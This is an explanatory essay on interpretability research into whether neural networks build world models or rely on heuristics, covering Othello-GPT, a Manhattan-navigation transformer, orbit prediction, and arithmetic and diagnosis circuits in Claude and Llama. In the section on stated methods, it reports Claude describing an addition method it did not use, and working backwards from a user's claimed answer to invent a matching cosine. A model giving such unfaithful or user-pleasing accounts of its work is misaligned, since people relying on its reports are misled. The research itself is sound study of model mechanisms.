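ARC Prize could read the rules that GPT-6 Astra wrote down as it played, but a network that outputs only moves leaves no such record. Researchers have closely studied two kinds of such network, one trained on Othello games written as lists of squares and the other on routes through Manhattan written as lists of turns. Neither kind received a board or a map. The ability claim is that each built a *world model*, an internal representation of the structure of its environment, and used it to choose moves. The lower-level explanation is that each learned statistical rules about which moves tend to follow others.

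### Legal moves without a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. Trapped discs change colour, and the same disc can change several times in a game. The legal next moves depend on the discs' current colours, which a list of earlier moves doesn't directly give.

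Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Othello-GPT is a small transformer (the kind of network behind chatbots) with eight layers. It received each square's name as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that C4 is next to B4. In new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

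Li and colleagues tested whether the network had memorised games by training another copy without any games that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02% on games it could not have seen. It therefore could not have been recalling whole games, but it could still have been using more general rules about which squares follow which.

### Reading the board from the activations

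Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe was wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than a linear probe on an untrained network. A probe with an extra layer was wrong on 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represented the board in a form too complicated for a linear probe to read.

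In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes had been less accurate because of how the discs were labelled. When they relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it was, a linear probe's accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

To see why, suppose one activation is +1 when the disc on a certain square belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 when it belongs to the opponent.

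| Whose turn | Disc on the square | Activation | Relative label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | black | +1 | mine |
| Black | white | −1 | yours |
| White | black | −1 | yours |
| White | white | +1 | mine |

A linear probe gives the activation a fixed weight, so it can separate "mine" from "yours" but not black from white, because each colour produces +1 on one player's turns and −1 on the other's. A probe with an extra layer can also use whose turn it is, which explains its success with the black and white labels. The "mine" and "yours" code suits the game because the rules are the same for both players, so a network that uses it needs only one procedure for finding legal moves.

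Other researchers have found signs of the board in other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the board even from an Othello network with a single layer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the study with seven kinds of language model and also found evidence of a board.

### Changing the board inside the network

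A network might represent the board without using that representation to choose moves. Li and colleagues tested this by editing the representation. Suppose it is Black's turn and a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order. Black can play on the empty square because that traps the white disc. If the white disc were black, the move would be illegal unless it trapped a disc along another line.

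Li and colleagues made this kind of change in the activations without changing the list of moves. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output was the new colour, and repeated this at several layers because later layers could otherwise use the original board. If the edited board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves missing from them. Across 1,000 edits, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if the edits had done nothing.

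They also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce. The average error fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have learned from any training game which moves follow such a position, so rules that go straight from one move to the next do not easily explain this result. The network's output changed as we would expect if it works out legal moves from a represented board.

Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler edit. They added a "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors. They could also remove a disc by adding an "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the edit.

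However, the network probably uses more than the board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. The few squares still empty by then are more likely to be legal moves, so a rule that ignores most of the board may be good enough. Editing the board late in the game still changed the predictions correctly, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99. Othello-GPT may therefore combine a world model with shortcuts, or make an initial prediction in its early layers and use the board to correct it in later ones.

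### A board built from local rules

In 2024, another group reported evidence in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* that Othello-GPT works out the board using many independent rules, each confined to a small part of it. One rule might be that if the opponent has just played on A4, B4 was mine and C4 was the opponent's, then B4 now belongs to the opponent. The researchers could not rule out that the network had also learned a single compact procedure, but they thought a collection of local rules was more likely.

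These local rules produce the network's representation of the board, so they are not evidence against a world model. The competing lower-level explanation was a set of rules that predict the next move without representing the board, and the editing experiments count against that. Even *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step process in which the network updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. The local rules explain how the first step works.

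A programmer would probably write the first step as a loop that replays the game, placing one disc at a time and turning over the trapped ones. Othello-GPT can't do this because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, a transformer doesn't loop, so replaying a 60-move game this way would take about 60 layers. Othello-GPT has eight, so it makes sense for it to apply many rules at once. A commenter on the 2024 report argued that this may be close to the best the network's design allows.

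The finding weakens the stronger claim that Othello-GPT has learned the general rule for turning over discs. If it has separate rules for separate parts of the board, those rules may not cover some unusual combinations of discs. Such gaps must be rare in random games, given the error rate of 0.01%, but someone who had listed the local rules could look for positions where they fail.

### Legal turns and impossible streets

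In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for a world model in a network's outputs instead. They represented Manhattan's streets as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links, and trained transformers on routes through them. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as N or SW. One network learned from the shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, a second from approximately shortest routes, and a third from random walks.

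Nearly every turn that these networks predicted was legal, but Vafa and colleagues show that this is weak evidence that the networks had learned a map. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns until all are full, and each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore proposed two harder tests. The first, *compression*, checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The second, *distinction*, uses routes that lead to different situations, and checks whether the network allows the continuations that are legal after only one route after that route and not the other. They also replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones, like detours, and checked whether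 the complete route was still valid.

| Training routes | Next turn legal (%) | Position read by a probe (%) | Compression (%) | Distinction, recall (%) | Valid routes with 75% detours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Approximately shortest | 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 | 0 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 | 74 |

The first network found the true shortest route 97% of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns, the share of its routes that were valid fell from 99% to 69%. The network trained on random walks was affected much less, presumably because its training had covered many more places reached by unusual routes.

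Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's outputs. Their program kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route could not be drawn without one. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others like flyovers. For comparison, they drew a map from correct routes in which they had changed turns at random, at the same rate as the network's errors. This map was much closer to the real Manhattan. They concluded that the network's internal map was incoherent.

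Training data made a similar difference in Othello. The network trained on random games did well on the same two tests, while one trained on championship games did badly and failed as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves.

### The map inside the random-walk network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk network, which they call TaxiGPT. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from rides passing through it and subtracted the average over all intersections. This gave each intersection its own direction in the activations. On new rides, they could read the taxi's position by finding the direction that most closely matched the network's activations. For 99.6% of intersections, this method was right at least 90% of the time.

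On its own, this adds little to the original study, in which a probe had already read the position with 99% accuracy. It matters more whether the network also represents the streets and uses its record of the position.

Beckmann and colleagues tested whether the network uses its representation of the taxi's position by changing that representation. They chose two intersections, each one turn away from the same destination but in different directions. With the taxi at the first, they subtracted the direction representing that intersection from the network's activations and added the one representing the second. If the network uses the represented position, it should now choose the turn that leads from the second intersection to the destination. In an initial set of 200 cases, it did so 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when they substituted a random intersection. Across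 the whole map, the edit worked in more than half the cases for 94% of the intersections they could test.

They looked for streets by training one probe for each compass direction to predict which intersection the taxi would reach by going that way. The probes were tested on starting points they had not trained on, so they could not simply have memorised where each street led. They chose correctly from 4,516 intersections 89.2% of the time, compared with 0.03% when the answers were shuffled. In a separate test without trained probes, Beckmann and colleagues activated one intersection, gave the network a turn and checked which other intersection became more active. The correct one ranked first 76.6% of the time.

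The network needs more than the map to get a taxi to its destination. Beckmann and colleagues also found a *goal compass*, two directions in the activations that together encode the destination's bearing. When they set it to north, for example, the taxi headed roughly north. When they removed it, at least 99.5% of turns were still legal, but the taxi reached its destination on only 23% of journeys of 18 to 32 moves, down from 94%.

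### How an accurate map produces wrong turns

TaxiGPT has 1,600 activations at each layer and stores more than 4,500 intersections as directions in that activation space, mostly within a much smaller part of it. The directions for different intersections therefore overlap, which is called *superposition*. Suppose a layer had two activations and stored intersection A as the direction (1, 0) and B as (0.8, 0.6). A linear probe that used these directions as its weights would give the following strengths.

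| The taxi is at A | Activations | Strength of A | Strength of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong signal, 5 × (1, 0), plus noise (0, 1) | (5, 1) | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Weak signal, 2 × (1, 0), plus noise (0, 1) | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The noise is the same in both cases, but when the signal is weak, B appears stronger and the network chooses a turn that is legal at B.

Many such confusions are harmless. In TaxiGPT, intersections with the same legal turns tend to be represented by similar directions, so when the network mistakes one intersection for another, a turn that is legal at one is often legal at the other. The network also estimates its position partly from the positions it represented over the last few moves, which often lets it recover.

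The signal becomes especially weak when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1% of situations in ordinary rides are like this, because the destination is usually close to the start, with a median distance of 9 moves. In the rides used to draw the map, the median distance was 32 moves, and 5.4% of situations were like this. These situations accounted for 57.4% of the rides that ended in an illegal turn.

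### Repairing the position

Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by repairing the activations just before an illegal turn. In about a quarter of the cases, the strongest signal came from a wrong intersection whose direction overlapped with that of the true one. Removing that signal cut the probability of an illegal turn by 55%, and clearing all the noise from the position code cut it by 80%. In another 24% of cases, the true intersection still had the strongest signal but others were also active, and clearing the noise cut the probability by 90%. In a further 29%, the true signal was so weak that a largely unrelated intersection had the strongest signal, and strengthening the true one cut the probability by 75%.

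They also produced the fault on purpose in rides where the network had the right position. When they weakened the true signal and added noise, the network began to choose illegal turns.

The last experiment repaired the position throughout a ride:

1. After each turn, a program found the taxi's true position by following its route on the real map.
2. The program added the direction for that intersection to the activations at layer 11.
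3. The network chose its next turn, without any other help.
4. The program repeated this until the ride ended, or stopped helping if the network made an illegal turn.

This detour test was harder than the random one because, on most moves, a program forced the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability.

| | Unaided (%) | Position supplied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Long rides without an illegal turn | 91.5 | 97.3 |
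| Detour rides that end at the destination | 63.1 | 71.9 |
| Compression score | 52.4 | 69.1 |

The repair prevented about two thirds of the illegal rides in the first test, but only about a quarter of the failures with detours. Losing track of its position therefore explains most of the network's illegal turns on long rides. Some of the detour failures don't involve illegal turns, since the unaided network stopped in the wrong place on about 11% of detour rides. The repair may also be imperfect, because the program edited only one layer.

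Beckmann and colleagues also offer a different explanation for the low compression score. They inspected 146 pairs of routes that led to the same place, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the activations at the end of both routes indicated the correct intersection. They then took pairs of 12-move routes and changed only the destination. The score was 98% for destinations one to four moves away and 17% for those more than 60 moves away. A pair passes only if the network gives every turn in 30 sampled continuations a probability above 1%, so one mistake late in a long continuation fails the pair. The score evidently depends on how hard the rest of the ride is, as well as on whether the network treats the two routes alike.

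### Why wrong turns don't reveal their cause

Suppose TaxiGPT turns east at an intersection with no street to the east. Its map may contain a false street there, or its map may be accurate but its record of its position may be one block off, at an intersection where turning east is legal. The output is the same in both cases. A program that draws a map from the outputs will draw a false street either way, because it is built on the assumption that the network always had the right position.

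The comparison with random errors makes it unlikely that the strange map came from isolated errors scattered evenly over the routes. But when a network loses track of its position, its errors concentrate in the situations where that happens. The comparison did not include errors of this kind, so it doesn't rule them out as the cause. The table shows which findings can distinguish between the explanations.

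| Finding in the random-walk network | Rules about turns, no map | Distorted map | Accurate map, position sometimes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all turns are legal | possible | possible | possible |
| Some routes require impossible streets | possible | expected | expected |
| Changing the represented position produces the right turn for the new place | unexpected | only where the map is right | expected |
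| Supplying the true position prevents most illegal turns on long rides | unexpected | unexpected | expected |

Reading the position from the activations would not distinguish between the last two explanations, because a network can represent intersections accurately but connect them wrongly. Distinguishing them requires the tests for streets, which were right in most but not all cases. Some of the missing streets may be failures of the probes, but the evidence doesn't show that every street in the internal map is correct.

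Beckmann and colleagues found little evidence of a street map inside the other two networks. They could reliably read only 12.7% of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes and 17.1% in the one trained on approximately shortest routes. Probes for the streets were right 23.5% and 12.2% of the time, respectively. Both networks did have a goal compass. The low scores depend partly on the method, because a trained linear probe could read position from the shortest-routes network with 92% accuracy. However, edits along that probe's directions rarely changed the turn as they should have. The original conclusion that these two networks had not recovered the street map still looks right, even though it relied on outputs.

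### Is an unreliable map enough?

The original study can be defended even for the random-walk network. Vafa and colleagues counted a network as having recovered the map only if it can generate all the valid routes and no others. TaxiGPT fails that standard regardless of what its activations contain. Anyone using it for directions will also care more about the failed detours than about the accuracy of a map it cannot always use. Vafa and colleagues were explicitly concerned with this kind of fragility.

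Queloz and Beckmann, two of the researchers who found the map, also think understanding requires more than a map. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), they argue that a model understands something when its internal procedures are sound, are used reliably and control its output. TaxiGPT comes close to meeting this standard on rides like those in its training, but not on long rides with repeated detours.

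The repair experiment doesn't remove this objection, because a program outside the network worked out the position. Similarly, Dan's vision-language models answered almost perfectly once they were given the objects' coordinates, but this didn't show that they could find the coordinates in a picture. The case for TaxiGPT is stronger, since it usually does find its own location. But if the claim is that it can navigate Manhattan, keeping track of its location is part of that ability, so its lapses can't be set aside the way an awkward answer format can.

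There is good evidence that TaxiGPT contains a largely accurate map and uses it, but it does not navigate reliably under the conditions of the detour test. Two smaller networks trained for longer on the same walks had maps of similar quality but lost their position less often, and they reached the destination on about 78% of detour rides. Their advantage seems to come from keeping track of position better, so engineers may gain more by adding training on long, unusual rides than by trying to correct the map.

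### From orbits to gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later derived those orbits from a law that also applies to other problems:

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law of gravitation. The law gives the force between two bodies as *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant.

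They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as sequences of positions. It predicted new systems almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet, supplying the correct force at 1% of the points in our own solar system. At the other points, it predicted the force poorly.

In a larger version, Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). The search worked, because it found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. They conclude that the network behaves as if it had separate rules for separate tasks.

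This method tests whether a network builds on a world model when it learns a new task, which the Othello edits do not test. Vafa and colleagues tried it on Othello too, assigning random labels to boards and training networks on a few examples. A network that relied on the board should give the same label to two games that lead to the same position. A transformer trained on 20 million games was no better at this than one with no such training, and worse at giving different positions different labels. The networks tended to treat two boards alike if both allowed the same next moves.

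Vafa and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks recover only enough of the board to find legal moves. But TaxiGPT also groups intersections by their legal turns, and it still represents the individual intersections, so a network can group by legal moves and have a detailed map. The Othello result is better evidence that further training doesn't use the board than that the network never represented it.

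Failing to find Newton's law in the orbit network also leaves open what the network did learn. It could predict positions by fitting an ellipse, as Kepler did, without computing a force. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) took up this possibility in a reply, *From Kepler to Newton*. They first found a problem with the original network's coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and given each one a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read positions from the network's codes for the symbols, a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. With positions this imprecise, the network would have trouble computing the distance in Newton's law.

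Liu and colleagues then trained their own transformers on ordinary numerical coordinates, adding noise to the inputs to keep small errors from building up. They varied how many past positions the network could use and trained linear probes to read either the force or the dimensions of the ellipse. The table gives the approximate *R*² of the best probe.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
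|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |

A network given a long history seems to fit an ellipse, while one given a short history seems to compute a force. The network with the long history also made more accurate predictions. So a network can have a coherent world model of orbits that is not Newton's, and testing only for Newton's law would miss it.

The result for two positions is less surprising than it looks. Over a short time step Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

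next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²

The first two terms are easy to compute from the input, so the network mainly has to work out the acceleration. In these simulations, the acceleration is also the force that the probe was meant to detect, because Liu and colleagues kept the gravitational strength and the masses fixed. Any network that predicted well from two positions would have to compute something very close to that force. But the network could not have learned how the force depends on mass, which was part of what Vafa and colleagues had tested.

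Liu and colleagues have a good explanation for one weakness of the original network, but their ellipses come from different networks trained on simpler data. They also relied on linear probes, which can't show that a network uses the ellipse it represents. To test this, researchers could change the represented ellipse, with an edit like those in Othello-GPT, and check whether the predicted positions move onto the new orbit.

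## Addition and medical diagnosis: what counts as having the ability once the mechanism is known?

Liu and colleagues never edited the ellipse in their orbit networks, so how those networks make their predictions is still partly a guess. Researchers have traced much more of how networks add numbers and suggest what to ask a patient. They still disagree about whether these mechanisms amount to the ability, because they often consist of rules that would be unreliable on their own.

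### Tracing the route to one answer

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps that led a model from one prompt to one answer. Single neurons make poor building blocks for such a diagram, in their view, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They therefore work with a substitute:

1. They train a second network to reproduce the output of the original's neurons, with a penalty that keeps most of its units inactive. These replacement units, called *features*, are often easier to interpret. One might respond only to mentions of Texas.
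2. They run a prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 3 and its connection to "Texas" has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1.5.
3. They prune the graph, removing features that hardly influence the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

The features never reproduce the model's original activations exactly. The difference goes into the graph as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model draws on. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

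A graph is therefore a hypothesis, which researchers test by changing the features' activity in the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and when they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. The graph also connected Dallas directly to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published cases from that quarter.

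### Reaching a symptom through a disease

In one of those cases, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answers were "visual disturbances" and protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not mention.

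The model might have identified the disease and then looked for its other symptoms, as a doctor would. A lower-level explanation is that it produced "visual disturbances" because that phrase often appears near the prompt's words in medical writing. In the graph, the patient's symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, which activated features for its other symptoms. Features for a competing diagnosis, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, were also active.

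When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the top answer changed to decreased appetite, a common sign of the competing diagnosis. This edit would not have disrupted a direct link from the words in the prompt to "visual disturbances". So for this prompt, the evidence favours the explanation that the model used the disease to reach its answer.

The preeclampsia graph is weaker evidence of good diagnosis. Pregnancy contributed most to the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure and then the other findings. Pregnancy is relevant, since the disease occurs only during it or soon afterwards, but a model could rely on it too heavily and still get this textbook case right. Another graph looks less like a doctor's reasoning. For a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, Claude suggested asking about chest pain. Features for a sudden loss of blood supply to the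 heart supported that answer, although none of his listed symptoms contributed much to them. Lindsey and colleagues say that the model seems to use many heuristics in parallel, some more clinically sound than others.

### Two rough paths to an exact sum

Ameisen and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 to get 95, one path estimates the size of the answer and a separate path computes the last digit. This does not look like the method taught in schools. On the first path, features that respond to something near 36 plus something near 60 activate another feature for sums near 92. On the second, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5.

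Neither path gives the answer alone, but together they do. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, and the one closest to 92 is 95. If a model picks the number with the right last digit that is closest to its estimate, it will be correct whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. An estimate of 89 is off by 6, so the model would wrongly choose 85.

The interventions mostly fit this account. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, which kept the tens digit and had the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, but by the same reasoning it should have given 92, so the account is incomplete.

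Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses parts of this mechanism outside arithmetic. The feature for 6 plus 9 is active in a list of academic citations, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The graph suggests that the model adds 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, and gets 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year became 1998. A memorised list of sums written with plus signs would not explain the feature's effect on the year.

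### Describing a method the model did not use

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same two paths as before, with no sign of the schoolbook method. Lindsey and colleagues explain the mismatch by how the model learns the two skills. It learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it develops the ability to add through training without anyone writing out the steps.

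Sometimes a model's stated method matches the one it used. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it working out the square root of 64, as it said. Another problem required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4 by hand. The cosine was too hard for Claude to calculate directly, and it worked backwards from the 4 to report a cosine of 0.8. Changing the user's answer changed this supposed calculation to fit, but did not affect the square root, which was correct every time.

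A model can also explain a method correctly but fail to carry it out. Queloz and Beckmann describe an example that Mancoridis and colleagues found in GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. But when it completed a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third with "soft". It then correctly answered that the two words do not rhyme. A correct explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model can carry out the method. A false explanation is also poor evidence that a model cannot do the task, since Claude gets the sum right even though its account of carrying the 1 is wrong about the mechanism.

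### From a memorised table to a general circuit

A *circuit* is a set of network components that together carry out a procedure. One of the clearest examples comes from a small network trained on modular addition, in which the count starts again after a fixed number, as on a clock. Queloz and Beckmann describe its discovery in 2022. The network had apparently memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. A researcher left it training while on holiday and returned to find that it could solve sums it had never seen.

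Others later worked out how the network adds. It represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Together they make 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is the position of 2. The network then has to convert the angle back into a number. Neighbouring numbers have similar angles, so to tell them apart it does the same addition on several circles that turn at different speeds.

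The table shows how this helps, using a simplified example with two circles. Each score is the cosine of the angle between the result and a candidate answer, so a perfect match scores 1.

| Candidate for 8 + 6 | Ordinary clock | Circle turning five times as fast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

On the ordinary clock, 3 scores almost as high as 2, and on the fast circle, 7 does. No candidate other than 2 scores more than 1 in total, so the right answer clearly has the highest score.

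Early in training, it was reasonable to say that this network had only memorised the examples, but later that was false. Its answers to the training examples would not have revealed the change, because a network that had only memorised them would also get them right.

### Rules that cover part of the range

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a less tidy mechanism for arithmetic in Llama-3-8B, an open language model. For each arithmetic operation, the 200 most important neurons in each of the later layers, about 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough to preserve most of the model's accuracy. Many neurons follow simple rules with a limited range. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, so on 226 − 68 it raises the score of the correct answer, 158.

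Suppose a second neuron favours results from 140 to 165 and a third favours results that end in 8. Only 158 satisfies all three. Nikankin and colleagues call such a collection of rules a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the model uses neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers. They matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule, but the standard was fairly loose. A neuron counted as a match if the problems that most activated it had more than 60% overlap with those the rule would predict.

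The rules apply to more than one way of writing a problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave Llama-3 models the same problems as symbols, as Python code and in words. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on multiplication was 75% with symbols, 97% with code and 65% with words. Many of the same neurons were important in all three formats. For addition and subtraction, the model performed nearly as well when the researchers preserved only 100 to 500 of these shared neurons in each later layer and replaced the activations of the rest with averages.

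When the model solved a problem in one format but failed it in another, Naganna and colleagues also tried copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications, while copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from how the shared circuit is activated, not from the model using a different circuit.

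The repair is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because it copied activations from layer 16 onwards, and a linear probe could already read the answer from layer 19. The repair may therefore have copied the finished answer into the failed run. The experiment shows that these neurons carry the answer, but not that the failed run had a working procedure that went unused.

### One mechanism for numbers and months

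Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how the closely related Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February, even though it represents the months in a circle and could have moved six places around it. It uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

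The addition depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. Feucht and colleagues switched off different neurons in the layer and measured the model's accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100:

| Neurons left working in layer 18 | Accuracy on addition (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 95 |
| All except the 28 | 24 |
| Only the 28 | 86 |

Each neuron belongs to a group whose response repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. For a sum of 14, the group with period 2 indicates an even number, and the group with period 5 indicates a number such as 4, 9, 14 or 19. The group with period 20 narrows these to 14, 34, 54 and so on. Switching off just the two neurons for odd and even shifted the model's predictions towards neighbouring answers.

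Knowing that a sum is even isn't enough to determine it, so someone who examined only the neurons for odd and even would find a crude heuristic. But the 28 neurons together add well enough for the model to use the result in several kinds of question. It can therefore be true both that the neurons implement a bag of heuristics and, at a higher level, that they compute the sum.

The mechanism can also work when the final answer is wrong. Llama-3.1-8B gets "twenty months after October" wrong. Feucht and colleagues copied activations from such failed questions into ordinary sums, and in 63% of cases the model then gave the correct total (here 30, since October is month 10). In those cases the model had done the addition but failed to convert the result into a month, so a test that used only months would underestimate its ability to add.

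Queloz and Beckmann call this circuit "truly general and reliable", which goes further than the evidence. The experiments covered positive numbers up to 100 in one model, and most of the drop from 95% to 86% came from sums of two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues suspect they missed some neurons with longer periods. They also did not test questions that require counting backwards, such as which month is four months before July.

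### When is an algorithm true of a network?

The schoolbook method and the two-path method both give 95, so matching the model's answers cannot show which method the model uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore require the intermediate steps of an explanation to match the model's own. *Causal abstraction* is one way to test for this match. Under this test, an algorithm is true of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network lead to matching outputs.

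Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it computes (*a* + *b*) + *c*. The algorithm has an intermediate variable, *S* = *a* + *b*. We run the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 7, then copy the activations that supposedly represent *S* from the second run into the first. The result depends on what those activations really represent:

| Content of the copied activations | Answer to the first problem after the copy |
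|---|---|
| *a* + *b* = 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| *b* + *c* = 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| The whole sum, 16 | 16 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |

All the procedures give 6 and 16 without the swap, but only the hypothesis predicts 12 with it. Researchers repeat the swap on many pairs of problems and report how often the output matches the prediction.

Feucht and colleagues took the part of the activations that represents the starting month in "six months after October" and copied it into "two months after April". If the model uses the algorithm, it should then answer December, two months after October. Swaps of this kind produced the predicted month more than 95% of the time when they were made just before the neurons of layer 18. The success rate was about 80 percentage points lower when they were made just after those neurons, which suggests that the model had by then combined the month with the number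 to be added.

To make a swap, researchers need a *map* between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be as complicated as we like. The paper also demonstrates the problem in language models with random weights, using sentences to complete such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". An untrained model can't do this task, but with a powerful enough map, the swaps matched the algorithm's predictions 100% of the time.

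A complicated map, like a powerful probe, can do the computation instead of the network. If every input produces different activations, the map can identify the input from them, carry out the algorithm itself and produce whatever activations lead to the required output.

Most researchers therefore allow only linear maps, which can pick out directions in the activations but can't do much calculation. A stricter rule would give each variable its own set of neurons. Any such restriction may miss an algorithm that the network stores in a more complicated form, as linear probes at first missed the board in Othello-GPT. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how much complexity to allow, but they found that the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as training went on. It is therefore useful to compare the trained network with an untrained copy using equally complex maps,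 as researchers do with probes.

Feucht and colleagues' result holds up well against this objection. Their maps were linear, and the ones for questions about months used only eight dimensions of the activations. They fitted the maps for addition and for months separately, then copied activations from one task to the other. Copying from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months tended to make the network answer February. We would not expect a map that had merely learned to produce the right months to work with activations from ordinary sums.

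### When a known circuit is idle

Researchers may find a reliable circuit for a task that is inactive on some of the problems. It follows that the model lacks the ability on those problems only if it has no other reliable circuit for them. Queloz and Beckmann use the term *localisation fallacy* for concluding from the circuit's inactivity that nothing reliable produced those answers, and that the model therefore lacks the ability there.

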